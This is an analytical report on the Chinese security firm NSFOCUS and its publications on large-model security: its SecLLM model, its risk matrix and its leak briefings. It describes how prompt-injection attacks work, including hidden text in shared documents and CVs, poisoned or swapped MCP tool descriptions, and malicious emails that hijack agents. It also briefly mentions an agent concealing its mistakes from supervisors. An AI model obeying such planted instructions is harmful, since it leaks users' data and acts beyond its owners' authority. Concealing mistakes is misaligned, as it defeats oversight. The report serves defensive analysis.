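# NSFOCUS's white papers and reports on the security of generative AI and large models

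## The company and what it has published on large models

NSFOCUS (绿盟科技) is a cybersecurity company based in Beijing. Since 2023 it has published white papers, incident reports and a risk table on large models (大模型). This is the usual Chinese term for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and similar general-purpose AI models. NSFOCUS also sells tools that run on large models and tools that protect them, so it has a commercial interest in the risks it describes.

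NSFOCUS was founded in April 2000. Its older business is conventional network defence, including intrusion prevention, web application firewalls, equipment that absorbs denial-of-service attacks, and related consulting and monitoring. Its customers include government bodies, banks, telecom operators and energy companies, and it has offices abroad, including in London and São Paulo, according to its annual report for 2023, *2023年年度报告* (2024). Its shares have traded on ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for growth companies, since 29 January 2014, according to the company profile in *全球云上数据泄露风险分析简报（第九期）* (2026), the ninth issue of NSFOCUS's briefing on data leaks from cloud services. The company has no controlling shareholder. At the end of 2024, the largest holder, Shen Jiye, had 10.04% of the shares, and two investors from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, acting in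 concert, had 8.63% between them, according to the summary of the company's 2024 annual report (NSFOCUS, 2025).

NSFOCUS runs eight research labs, two of which are most relevant to AI. Xingyun Lab (星云) works on cloud security and produced the cloud leak briefing. Tianshu Lab (天枢) works on what the company calls data intelligence, and its 2023 output included a paper on detecting web attacks with AI. The risk matrix, the company's best-known classification of large-model dangers, came from an "AI security research team" that the annual report does not link to either lab.

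NSFOCUS began its large-model work in 2023, when its revenue fell 36%, from 2.63 billion yuan to 1.68 billion, and it lost 977 million. Management blamed smaller customer budgets, slow tenders and tougher competition, while staff and research costs kept rising. Revenue has since recovered most of the way to its 2022 level. The figures for 2025 are in NSFOCUS's *2025 年度利润分配预案* (2026), a filing in which the board proposed paying no dividend.

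| Year | Revenue (million yuan) | Change on the year | Net loss (million yuan) | R&D spending (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,681 | −36.1% | 977 | 678 |
| 2024 | 2,358 | +40.3% | 365 | 633 |
| 2025 | 2,541 | +7.8% | 45 | 576 |

Revenue in 2025 was still about 3% below its 2022 level. Research spending fell from 40% of revenue in 2023 to under 23% in 2025. This saved roughly 100 million yuan, which is small compared with the reduction of more than 900 million yuan in the company's loss. Guo and Fan (2026), in *2026 年有望迎经营拐点*, a note for the brokerage Huatai, forecast a profit of 133 million yuan for 2026.

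### AI for security and the security of AI

"AI security" can refer to AI for security, which means using AI to defend ordinary computer systems, for example by having a model pick out likely break-ins from thousands of firewall alerts. It can also refer to the security of AI, or protecting AI systems themselves, such as by stopping users from tricking a bank's chatbot into revealing another customer's balance. NSFOCUS makes the same distinction in its 2024 summary, where it reports more investment in both.

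NSFOCUS has much longer experience with using AI for security than with securing large models. The company announced a "smart security" plan in 2015, put AI detection algorithms into products in 2017 and launched AI-assisted security operations in 2020, according to Huatai Research (华泰研究), in *24 年经营质量显著恢复* (2025). Its 2023 annual report set out a four-part programme on the security of large models: research on making AI itself more robust, private, fair and explainable; work on the data that users may leak when they use large models; methods for evaluating models; and live attack-and-defence exercises built around them.

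The term *prompt injection* recurs in NSFOCUS's writing. It means text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. NSFOCUS describes an example in its ninth leak briefing. An attacker shares a document containing invisible text. When an employee asks Google's Gemini assistant to summarise the week's shared documents, the hidden text makes the assistant search the employee's mail for passwords.

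An *AI agent* is a model that can use tools to take actions as well as answer questions. For example, an agent asked to arrange a meeting reads the calendar and sends the invitations. The *Model Context Protocol*, or MCP, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, so that one calendar connector can work with models from several companies. *Red teaming* means attacking a system with its owner's permission, such as when a hospital hires testers to try to trick its chatbot into revealing patient records.

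*Content safety* (内容安全) is broader than an English reader may expect. It means that a model's output complies with law and regulation, which in China also cover political content. A model that explains how to buy an illegal gun fails the test, and so may one that gives the wrong answer about a political leader. The China Computer Federation, a professional body that runs a research fund with NSFOCUS, gave a typical list in its 2024 call for proposals (CCF, 2024). The list starts with politically and militarily sensitive questions, followed by harm to national sovereignty and image, terrorism and violence, vulgar or sexual speech, controlled goods such as guns and drugs, and a loose category of improper speech.

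### The publications in order of date

The list below gives NSFOCUS's main publications on large models. The company wrote all of them, and the entries name the team where it is known.

- **2023 in Chinese, January 2024 in English.** A technical white paper on SecLLM, a large model for security work. NSFOCUS (2024) announced the English edition on 25 January, but the Chinese title already stands among the year's publications in the 2023 annual report.
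- **November 2024.** *AI大模型安全威胁矩阵2024*, the first risk matrix, by the AI security research team. It is a table of the risks that large models face in training, deployment and use.
- **March 2025.** An incident report on five data leaks connected with large models.
- **2 October 2025.** NSFOCUS's *Building a Full-Lifecycle Defense System for Large Language Model Security* (2025), a company post about a product launch in Beijing.
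- **January 2026.** The ninth cloud leak briefing, from the company's innovation research institute and Xingyun Lab. It covers ten incidents from November and December 2025, four of which involve AI.
- **January 2026.** NSFOCUS's *网络安全 2026* (2026) ("Cybersecurity 2026"), a yearbook on policy and threats in which AI is one subject among many.
- **29 January 2026.** An enhanced version of the risk matrix, which NSFOCUS announced in English from its California office.
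- **20 February 2026.** NSFOCUS's *AI-Empowered Cybersecurity* (2026), a post on how attackers used AI in 2025.
- **From August 2026.** Posts on single cases, under the heading "AI Security Incident Case". One concerns a flaw in Nvidia's NemoClaw framework, another a method of stealing the hidden reasoning of commercial models.

The white paper is about a model that NSFOCUS built to help defenders, while most of the later publications treat large models as systems that need protection. These later publications are tables, periodic briefings and short posts, and most of them depend on incidents that other firms discovered.

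### The SecLLM white paper

NSFOCUS had launched the model by the start of September 2023. In China Daily's *NSFocus harnesses AI to bolster network security* (2023), Ye Xiaohu, the chief technology officer, said the plan was for a system to assist decisions in security operations. The product, NSFGPT, is sold in China as 风云卫 and is based on a technology called SecLLM. The company has since built NSFGPT into its other tools.

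NSFOCUS's *SecLLM*, the company's overview of the white paper, lists seven key technologies for adapting a large model to security work. The developers first collect security data. They then train the model further on it, spreading the computation over many processors, and fine-tune the result on examples of particular jobs, such as sorting alerts. Other methods make the finished model answer faster. The developers also align the model with human judgements to control what it says. The model learns to call existing security tools when a task is too complex for text alone, and a customer can run the whole system privately.

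On the download page for *Enhancing Network Security with SecLLM*, NSFOCUS stresses that it trained the model on valuable security data that are not public. These data are the part a competitor would find hardest to copy. The page also describes a loop in which the model keeps learning from real operations.

The overview gives ten uses:

- finding vulnerabilities in code and suggesting repairs;
- answering security questions;
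- combining threat intelligence from several sources;
- extracting information about ransomware;
- tracing relationships in the software supply chain;
- assessing what a company exposes to the internet;
- supporting attack-and-defence drills;
- parsing security logs;
- judging whether an event is a real threat;
- acting as a "copilot" that carries out an operator's decisions through other tools.

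All ten concern the use of AI for security. The risks of the model itself get much less coverage. Two of the seven technologies relate to them: content control, which is meant to keep the output acceptable, and private deployment, which keeps a customer's data on its own premises. On the download page, NSFOCUS calls the model's inherent security "a prerequisite" and promises to protect user privacy, secure data and prevent misuse. These promises appear in sales text, and neither page includes a test that supports them.

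Neither page discusses prompt injection, which is a gap because a model that parses logs reads text that attackers wrote. An intruder can put an instruction into a web request, which the server records in the log and the model later reads. If the model can also call tools, a successful injection could do more than produce a wrong summary.

In its 2023 annual report, NSFOCUS rated NSFGPT at the level of a junior attack-and-defence expert and counted more than 500 scenarios for its use. The 2024 summary gives more specific figures from the company's own security operations centre. NSFOCUS says AI cut average detection and response times there by more than half and judged over 70% of attacks automatically. It says the centre also produced more than 8,000 high-quality data items for further training, which raised the model's accuracy in recognising successful attacks "2.8 times".

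The share of attacks judged automatically does not measure how many were judged correctly. If "2.8 times" means that accuracy was multiplied by 2.8, the model was right at most 36% of the time before the extra training, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. That would be a large improvement from a poor start. The company's auditor approved its 2024 accounts, but an audit of accounts does not cover claims like these.

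The only outside result is NSFOCUS's second place in a 2024 test of AI for cybersecurity run by CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response centre. This is better evidence than anything the company measured itself, but NSFOCUS notes in its yearbook that CNCERT ran the 2024 round by invitation and opened it through a public notice only in 2025. The result shows that the system was competitive among the invited entrants. It doesn't show how the system compares with the wider market or whether the model can withstand attack.

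### Partners and the research fund

A search found no large-model reports that NSFOCUS issued jointly with a research institute or an industry alliance. The company runs a joint data security laboratory with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, but the product it credits to the partnership in its 2023 report is a "data safe" for processing sensitive data on protected hardware. NSFOCUS also belongs to national standards bodies and applied to help draft more than eighty cybersecurity standards in 2023. In 2024 it founded its own large-model community.

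NSFOCUS's best-documented partnership related to large models is the "Kunpeng" research fund, which it runs with the China Computer Federation. The 2024 call, dated 21 August, offered one-year grants to senior academics in four directions: data security, AI security, cloud security, and attack and defence. Each project was to receive at least 80,000 yuan in principle. The call lists 23 topics, so one minimum grant per topic would total 1.84 million yuan, or about 0.3% of the company's R&D spending that year.

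Eight of the topics fall under AI security, and six of those are really AI for security, such as spotting phishing sites or repairing faulty code with a large model. Only two concern the security of AI. One is about poisoning, in which an attacker feeds false data to a recommendation algorithm to steer what it recommends. The other, on assessing the risks of large models, is the most ambitious entry in the group and has four separate goals:

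- a system that writes its own test prompts for risky subjects, at least 90% of them usable;
- a classifier that separates ordinary prompts from jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) and from attempts to hijack its task, with at least 90% accuracy, in five or more languages and within a second;
- a content-safety detector with accuracy and recall of at least 90% and a false-alarm rate under 5%;
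- a framework for evaluating models that handle images or sound as well as text, with at least 1,500 test samples.

These are targets that CCF and NSFOCUS set for applicants, not results. They show which abilities the company wanted in 2024 but did not yet consider settled. The grant terms also suggest that the company wanted these abilities. Researchers had to hand over prototypes, in most cases with source code. They and their universities share the intellectual property with NSFOCUS, but the company may use it first and free of charge. The final presentations were scheduled for November 2025.

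## How the risk matrix classifies large-model risks

NSFOCUS's risk matrix classifies each risk by the part of an AI system it affects and the stage of the system's life to which it belongs. When NSFOCUS (2026) announced the enhanced version on 29 January, it listed five areas (foundational, data, model, application and identity security) and three stages (training, deployment and application). "Application" refers both to an area, the software around the model, such as a chat service and its tools, and to a stage, the period in which people use the system.

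"Foundational" is the least clear of the five areas. The Chinese term in NSFOCUS's yearbook is 大模型基座, literally "the large model's base". Since the model has its own area, the base is probably the hardware and software that run it.

### The older entries

NSFOCUS published the full 2026 table only as a picture. The text of the release describes the 14 risks that the company added and does not list the entries from 2024. NSFOCUS named many older risks in its other writing, however, and they fit the five areas roughly as follows:

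- **Foundational:** flaws in programs such as Ollama and Ray, which run models or spread their work over many machines. NSFOCUS also warns of attacks that use up a model's computing capacity.
- **Data:** false or malicious training material, private details in that material, copyright infringement and bias, all of which appear in NSFOCUS's *Securing the AI Revolution* (2025).
- **Model:** backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), jailbreaks and model inversion. In model inversion, as NSFOCUS (2025) explains in a post on its testing tool, an attacker queries a model repeatedly and works out from the answers what its training data contained.
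- **Application:** "role escape", in which a user talks a customer-service bot out of its assigned role, and ordinary web attacks on the software around the model.
- **Identity:** users or agents that pass as someone else, or that have more access than their job requires.

The Chinese security company 360 sorts some of these risks differently. It uses three layers (model, framework and application), and its *大模型安全漏洞报告* puts data poisoning in the model layer.

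In its October 2025 post, NSFOCUS recommended that organisations running their own models sort risks by stage, and that those calling a commercial model over the internet look at how they connect to it. Customers of a commercial model have little control over its training, so they can do little about the third of the table that covers training risks.

### The 14 risks added in January 2026

Six of the additions concern agents in general, five concern MCP, and three concern multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. None is in the foundational area.

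| Area | NSFOCUS's name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and privilege | Unauthorized Access to System Resources via MCP | An attacker uses a connected tool to reach sensitive files or systems. |
| Identity and privilege | Privilege Escalation in Action Module | The part of an agent that carries out actions has faulty permission controls, so the agent does more than its owner allowed. |
| Identity and privilege | Multi-Agent Identity Spoofing | An attacker poses as a trusted agent to get past identity checks. |
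| Application and behaviour | MCP Tool Poisoning Attack | An attacker puts malicious instructions in a tool's description, and they change how the model behaves. |
| Application and behaviour | MCP Hidden Instruction Attack | An attacker uses special tags or encoding to conceal instructions in a tool's description. |
| Application and behaviour | MCP Carpet-bombing Scam | Someone adds malicious instructions to a tool's description after the customer has approved the tool. |
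| Application and behaviour | MCP Instruction Override Attack | Malicious instructions replace the function of a legitimate tool and leave a lasting way in. |
| Application and behaviour | Environment Injection Attack | An agent finds instructions that an attacker left in outside material, such as a web page, and acts on them. |
| Application and behaviour | Unexpected Code Execution | An agent runs code that its owner did not expect, which can let an intruder in or alter data. |
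| Application and behaviour | Multi-modal Collaborative Injection Attack | An attacker spreads an instruction over several kinds of input, such as a picture and its caption. |
| Model algorithms | Multi-modal Content Compliance Risk | A model combines text, images or sound into forbidden content that filters miss. |
| Model algorithms | Intent Disruption & Goal Manipulation | Certain inputs draw an agent away from its task and towards another goal. |
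| Model algorithms | Cross-modal Hallucination | A model produces false or contradictory content in different media, such as a chart that does not match its text. |
| Data | Cascading Hallucination Attack | False information enters a memory that several agents share and spreads among them. |

Four of the entries are attacks through MCP tool descriptions: tool poisoning, hidden instructions, the "carpet-bombing scam" and instruction override. An MCP tool comes with a short description of what it does and how to call it. This description is part of the model's input, so whoever writes it can give the model instructions.

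These four entries overlap heavily, so the 14 names describe fewer than 14 separate dangers. Poisoning is the general method, hiding conceals it, the scam delays it until after approval, and override is one possible effect. A single malicious tool could fit all four entries if its provider waited for approval and then added a concealed instruction that took over another tool.

"Carpet-bombing scam" is probably a mistranslation of "rug pull", the common English term for winning people's trust and then betraying it. The technology site Meta Intelligence uses "rug pull". "Rug" seems to have become "carpet-bombing" when the term was translated into Chinese and back.

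NSFOCUS's English release also wrongly expands MCP as "Multi-Agent Communication Protocols" instead of Model Context Protocol. This could mislead readers into thinking that the danger lies in messages between agents rather than in tools, although the definitions of the individual attacks do refer to tools. NSFOCUS edited the page on 17 April 2026 but did not correct the error.

An example from a slide presentation on the website of W3C, the web standards body, illustrates the multimodal entries. Without accessing a self-driving car's software, an attacker puts up a large poster of a curving road beside a real road. The car, relying on its camera, mistakes the poster for the road ahead and steers into it.

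### From content to "intent sovereignty"

NSFOCUS attributes the new entries to a shift in AI security over three years. In 2024, it says, the main concern was content, meaning what a chatbot might say and whether its answers complied with the rules. In 2025, MCP tools spread and connected models to business systems. The main problem became trust in the "call chain", the series of requests that runs from a model to a tool and then to a system such as a customer database. For 2026, NSFOCUS expected the emphasis to move to "intent sovereignty", which means stopping attackers from changing an agent's goals by tampering with the information it takes in.

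An agent should take its goals only from people with the authority to set them, and treat everything else it reads as information. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise the week's invoices, and one invoice contains the line "pay this account first". The agent may mention the line in its summary, but it shouldn't make the payment.

This is difficult because a language model receives the manager's request and the invoice as one stream of text. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 调研报告* (Wu, 2024) gives the root cause of prompt injection as the model's inability to tell instructions from outside data.

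NSFOCUS's account of 2024 matches what speakers said at its conference that year. *能否用AI防范AI?* (Zhang, 2024) quotes Feng Dengguo, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who named false information from hallucinations as one of the main risks of large models.

But attacks on a model's intent are older than the three phases suggest. Prompt injection was the first entry in a 2023 list of large-model risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Wu's summary of that list includes one such attack, in which a job applicant puts invisible text in a CV telling the employer's model to rate it as excellent. The main change since then is the size of the possible damage, because a hijacked agent can send money or delete files, not just give bad advice as a hijacked CV screener does.

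Events in 2026 partly support NSFOCUS's forecast. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read mail and run commands, spread quickly early in the year. NSFOCUS's *OpenClaw Open Source AI Agent Application Attack Surface and Security Risk System Analysis* describes a malicious email that made the agent carry out an attacker's commands without the user clicking anything. NSFOCUS also posted two cases from August. One, a flaw in Nvidia's NemoClaw that let a malicious web page plant lasting hidden instructions in a model, fits the forecast well. The other, the theft of hidden reasoning from commercial models, has little to do with an agent's intent.

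### Example: a bank's support agent

A bank might have a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and drafts replies. The agent also checks postal addresses with an outside tool, which it reaches through MCP. Under NSFOCUS's definitions, some of the agent's risks fall in the areas below. The text of the release gives no stages for the new entries, so the stages are this report's judgement.

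| What could go wrong | Area | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| The bank trains the model on old emails that contain account numbers. | Data | Training |
| The bank fails to fix a known flaw in the software that runs the model. | Foundational | Deployment |
| The bank lets the agent open any account, when it needs only the sender's. | Identity | Deployment |
| The address tool's provider adds malicious instructions after the bank has approved the tool. | Application | Deployment or application |
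| A customer's email contains hidden instructions for the agent. | Application or model | Application |
| The agent saves a wrong fee in a shared memory, and a second agent repeats it in letters. | Data | Application |

The email with hidden instructions fits two cells. It is an environment injection attack, which NSFOCUS files under application security, because the attacker put the instructions in material that the agent reads. It is also intent disruption and goal manipulation, which NSFOCUS files under model algorithms, because the agent abandons the customer's question for the attacker's goal. If the agent then opens a stranger's account, the attack also involves the identity area.

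The overlap does little harm if the bank uses the matrix as a checklist. It matters more if the bank uses the cells to divide up work, and NSFOCUS does advise organisations that run their own models to assign security duties by role. The team in charge of the mail software and the model team could each expect the other to deal with such emails.

A table of separate cells is also a poor way to show how an attack unfolds. According to 环球网's *360发布AI Agent攻防演练指南 攻击面防护向智能体延伸*, 360 describes an agent as a chain linking models, tools, data and business processes, along which a permissions fault can spread quickly. Trend Micro's *不受控制的 AI* argues more broadly that the industry's work on AI risk neglects the link between causes and the circumstances of an attack.

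NSFOCUS used a different scheme for OpenClaw. It divided the agent into four layers: the entry point for instructions, the model that makes decisions, the part that carries them out, and the plug-in marketplace. In the bank's case, the email arrives at the entry layer and misleads the model at the decision layer, and the execution layer then opens the wrong account. Tracing the email along a single path makes it easier to see where the bank could have stopped it.

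### Comparison with OWASP's lists

OWASP is best known for its top-ten lists, which rank the most serious risks in a field and advise how to fix them, as Trend Micro's *OWASPが提示するAIリスクのTop 10を読み解く* (2024) explains. NSFOCUS bases part of its risk assessment on OWASP's list for LLM applications, so the list and the matrix may well overlap in part.

None of the 14 new names appears in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list, but the list covers several of the same risks under other names. Its first entry, prompt injection, covers at least six of the additions: environment injection, multimodal injection and the four attacks through tool descriptions. "Excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more power than it needs, covers much of privilege escalation, and "misinformation" covers cross-modal hallucination.

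The names are much closer to those in OWASP's February 2025 guide to agent threats, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*. Five of NSFOCUS's 14 additions correspond to threats in the guide, which lists 15.

| NSFOCUS, January 2026 | OWASP, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cascading Hallucination Attack | Cascading Hallucination Attacks |
| Intent Disruption & Goal Manipulation | Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation |
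| Unexpected Code Execution | Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks |
| Multi-Agent Identity Spoofing | Identity Spoofing & Impersonation |
| Privilege Escalation in Action Module | Privilege Compromise |

"RCE" stands for remote code execution, or running code on someone else's computer. Only "Cascading Hallucination Attack" matches OWASP's name apart from the plural, but "Intent Disruption" looks like OWASP's "Intent Breaking" translated into Chinese and back. NSFOCUS probably took several of these entries from OWASP, though it doesn't credit OWASP in the release.

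The other nine additions are the five MCP risks, environment injection and the three multimodal risks. At least two of the MCP attacks, tool poisoning and the rug pull, were already known by those names, and OWASP now has a separate top ten for MCP, according to Meta Intelligence. The matrix is therefore mainly a collection of known risks, which weakens any claim that NSFOCUS discovered them. This is not a defect in a reference table, and borrowing from OWASP makes the matrix easier to compare with other companies' work.

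### Whether the matrix sets priorities

The text of the release groups the new matrix's 14 risks by area and gives no likelihood or severity for any of them, although NSFOCUS says the matrix lets companies "accurately identify risk priorities". A bank could not tell from these descriptions whether a poisoned tool deserves more attention than a chart that contradicts its caption.

Two Chinese research groups have published methods that do grade risks. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main large-model risks into high, medium and low. It uses a modified version of DREAD, an older method that scores a threat by its damage, how easily attackers can reproduce, exploit and discover it, and how many users it affects. *基于业务场景的大模型安全风险评估体系研究* (Wei, Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2026) scores risk by business setting, including the model's role in it, and tries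 the method on a large model in the power industry.

In its October 2025 post, NSFOCUS said it decides which risks to handle first by assessing each customer through compliance checks, security tests and red teaming. This is sensible, because the same risk can be serious for one company and irrelevant to another. For example, a bank whose agent uses no MCP tools can ignore five of the 14 additions. But it means that the priorities come from an assessment, which NSFOCUS sells, and the matrix only lists what to check.

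Figures on likelihood exist for some of these risks. NSFOCUS's yearbook summarises a 2025 test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. With common jailbreaking methods, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NSFOCUS criticises the evaluation for tying technical tests to national strategy, and the models are now old. Still, a bank choosing a model for its agent would learn more about the risk of hijacking from a current test of this kind than from a matrix entry without a number.

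### Leaks, forbidden content and misuse

The additions have no separate entry for data leakage. The only new data risk is false information that spreads between agents. Leaks appear as a possible result of other risks, such as unauthorised access through a tool. NSFOCUS's older examples include model inversion and private details in training data. A misconfigured database would presumably belong in the foundational area, which received no new entries, even though the yearbook lists misconfiguration as the leading cause of the cloud leaks it studied in 2025.

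Most attacks on models themselves are also older, such as backdoors and jailbreaks. Of the three new model risks, only intent disruption clearly involves an attacker. The other two, cross-modal hallucination and non-compliant content, can occur in ordinary use.

The matrix adds one entry under content safety, for content that breaks the rules across several media. For instance, a harmless photograph and a harmless caption can insult someone when they appear together. NSFOCUS's existing tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has five classes of forbidden content and 31 subclasses. They check whether a model refuses the questions it should refuse and answers the ones it should answer, so a model can fail by being too cautious. The standard makes content safety much easier to measure than most other risks in the matrix.

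None of the 14 additions directly covers deliberate misuse by a model's own users, such as a criminal asking a working model to write phishing emails. NSFOCUS's testing tool does have a category for this, called "model function abuse", with phishing emails and malicious code as examples. Other Chinese institutions give misuse more prominence. Alibaba Cloud and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024), in *大模型安全研究报告*, name malicious use alongside technical limitations as a source of risk. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) devotes a whole report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, to misuse by terrorists, criminal gangs and other non-state groups. NSFOCUS may give misuse less prominence because it sells protection to organisations that run AI systems, and the victims of a phishing email are usually someone else.

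The additions also have no entry for a model that acts against its developers or owners for reasons of its own. Unexpected code execution and privilege escalation come close, since an agent could exceed its permissions without any attacker. However, NSFOCUS describes privilege escalation as a failure of permission management, and neither definition mentions the model's own goals. An agent at the bank that concealed its mistakes from its supervisors would fit neither definition well.

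OWASP's 2025 guide does include this possibility, listing "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors" among its fifteen agent threats. If NSFOCUS worked from that guide, it saw the category and chose not to add it, possibly because security companies usually catalogue weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Trend Micro notes that an AI system going off course is not a vulnerability in that sense, although the company links uncontrolled AI to nearly every risk on OWASP's earlier LLM list.

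## What the incident reports show about data leaks

NSFOCUS uses the same method for its cloud leak briefings and for its March 2025 post on large-model leaks.

### How NSFOCUS makes a briefing

NSFOCUS's researchers pick cases from recent public disclosures. For each one, they give the date and the amount of data leaked, retell what happened and analyse the cause. They also assign each case a standard incident category from Verizon, the American telecom company, which publishes a yearly study of data breaches. Finally, they list the relevant techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For example, "unsecured credentials" is technique T1552, so a company that reads about leaked keys can look up that number for advice on detection.

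Each case ends with links to sources, which in the ninth briefing are mostly news sites or the blogs of security companies such as Wiz, a cloud specialist. NSFOCUS says it has detected millions of exposed cloud systems, but it doesn't present any of the ten cases as its own discovery.

### Five incidents in early 2025

NSFOCUS's March post, *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis* (2025), covers five cases from January and February 2025. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that released its R1 model that January, appears in four of them.

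| Case | What leaked | Amount | Cause | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's database | Chat histories, keys and internal records | About a million lines of logs | The database had no access control. | Wiz |
| Fake DeepSeek software packages | Developers' passwords and keys | Over 200 downloads in 17 countries | Developers mistook the packages for real ones. | Positive Technologies |
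| "LLMjacking" | Keys to paid model services | Over 2 billion tokens of illicit use | Web flaws and configuration mistakes exposed the keys. | Sysdig |
| OmniGPT, a chatbot platform | Contact details, billing data and conversations | Over 30,000 users and 34 million lines of chat | Unknown | The seller, on a criminal forum |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | Keys for various online services | 11,908 keys | Web developers left keys in their pages. | Truffle Security |

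In LLMjacking, thieves use stolen keys to run AI models at the key owner's expense and sell access to other people. Model providers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that is often part of a word, and Sysdig found that LLMjacking could cost a victim up to $100,000 a day. This shows why AI keys are worth stealing, although LLMjacking is more a theft of service than a data leak.

Some of the post's details are unreliable. NSFOCUS calls all 11,908 keys in Common Crawl "DeepSeek" keys. That label is almost certainly wrong, because the archive covers 47.5 million hosts and NSFOCUS itself reports that about 1,500 of the keys in the same archive belonged to Mailchimp, an email marketing service. NSFOCUS also classifies the OmniGPT case under "Miscellaneous Errors", although it doesn't know the cause and suggests several kinds of deliberate attack as possible causes.

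None of the five incidents, as NSFOCUS describes them, required an attack on a model. Where the cause is known, it was an open database, a fake package or a poorly protected key, all common problems before large models existed.

### The ninth briefing

The ninth briefing covers six cases besides its four on AI. Three involve stolen credentials or attacks on the software supply chain (the outside code and services a company relies on). The other three involve severe flaws in React, MongoDB and Oracle's E-Business Suite, which are all widely used.

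The first AI case is Wiz's *Exposure Report*, a study of leaked keys at AI start-ups. Researchers searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for secrets belonging to companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading private AI firms. Of the companies with a presence there, 65% had leaked passwords or keys that Wiz verified, often in deleted copies of code or in employees' personal projects. One token gave access to about 1,000 private models, and other keys exposed training data. Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply.

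NSFOCUS repeats the main figures correctly, but its title gives misconfigured cloud systems as the cause, which Wiz doesn't mention. In its analysis, NSFOCUS blames developers who rushed to publish files containing keys, which is much closer to Wiz's findings.

The second case concerns custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose and can connect to outside services. ChatGPT's servers did not properly check where those connections led, so a researcher could make a server fetch information from its own internal cloud network, including an access token for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Depending on its permissions, such a token could give an attacker control of cloud resources. NSFOCUS credits the finding to the research group OpenSecurity. The case's title refers to "large amounts" of leaked credentials, but the text describes only a researcher's test and gives no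 number of affected systems.

The third case is the hidden-text attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise. NSFOCUS credits Noma Security with finding the flaw and gives two causes. Gemini treated text in a shared document as a command, and the chat window loaded images from outside addresses, which let an attacker send stolen data out. Mail, calendars and files were all at risk. Google separated Gemini's sources of information and cleaned its output before the details became public in December.

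The fourth case, which has similar causes, involves Vincent AI, an assistant from the legal research service vLex that reads case files lawyers upload. The assistant could follow instructions hidden in a document, and the website displayed whatever page code it produced. An attacker could therefore make a false login window appear inside the real site and collect a lawyer's password. NSFOCUS does not say who discovered the flaw. It says the flaw affected more than 200,000 law firms, but this is probably the number of vLex's customers, not the number of victims.

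NSFOCUS reports no theft in any of these four cases. The start-ups exposed their keys, but in the other three the briefing describes only what an attacker could have done. The thefts it does describe involved more conventional software. For example, Dartmouth College and the University of Pennsylvania confirmed leaks after attackers exploited the Oracle flaw. Malicious code in packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, collected about 400,000 distinct secrets.

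AI keys also turned up in one of the supply-chain cases. Docker Hub is a public library of container images, which package a program with the files it needs to run. *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025), a study for the security company Flare, reports 10,456 images from November 2025 that exposed at least one key. Flare traced some of them to 101 companies, including a major national bank. About a quarter of developers removed an exposed key within two days, but most did not cancel it, so anyone who had copied it could still use it.

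NSFOCUS puts the number of exposed AI keys at more than 4,000, while Morag says "almost 4,000". The briefing cites an article on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, instead of Flare's study, which may explain the discrepancy. AI keys were the most common type, partly because seven of the 15 kinds of key Flare looked for belonged to AI services.

### Where the AI cases fit in the risk matrix

The briefing does not place its cases in NSFOCUS's risk matrix. The closest matches are probably these:

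| Case | Closest entry | Area | Stage | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups' leaked keys | None of the 14 new entries | Identity | Deployment | Poor |
| ChatGPT's custom GPTs | Ordinary web attack on the software around a model | Application | Application | Good |
| Gemini Enterprise | Environment Injection Attack | Application | Application | Good |
| vLex's Vincent AI | Environment Injection Attack | Application | Application | Good |

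The leaked keys fit loosely under identity, because anyone who holds a key can pass as its owner. But people made the mistake while writing and sharing code, and that work doesn't clearly fit any of NSFOCUS's three stages.

The Gemini and vLex cases closely match the definition of environment injection, but they also involved an old kind of web flaw that the entry does not cover, in which a page displays unchecked material. Stricter checks on the output could have blocked both routes, even if the models still obeyed the hidden text.

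NSFOCUS's *Protecting AI Security*, a post on three other incidents from 2025, mentions the matrix but does not assign the incidents to its entries. One of the incidents also fits environment injection. Invariant, a security company, reported that a public post on GitHub could make a developer's AI agent leak private code. The case also involves the identity area, because the agent had access to all of the developer's projects.

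### How far to trust the briefings

The cases do not show how common any kind of leak is. *The Escalating AI Security Threat in the Cloud* (2026) counts 48 "typical" data breaches in 2025 and says 21 of them (44%) directly involved AI. But NSFOCUS chose the 48 and does not explain how. A team with a growing interest in AI would tend to choose more AI cases, even if AI's share of all leaks stayed the same.

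The ninth briefing has the same problem on a smaller scale. NSFOCUS says that web application attacks and system intrusions caused 60% of the leaks, or six of the ten cases it chose. It also describes a new trend of attackers using AI models to get into cloud systems, but its main example is the custom GPT flaw, which a researcher found in a test.

The percentages also depend on labels that NSFOCUS applies inconsistently. It has filed keys that developers left in public places under three different Verizon categories:

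- "Miscellaneous Errors" for the keys in Common Crawl;
- "Basic Web Application Attacks" for the start-ups' keys on GitHub;
- "Lost and Stolen Assets" for the keys on Docker Hub.

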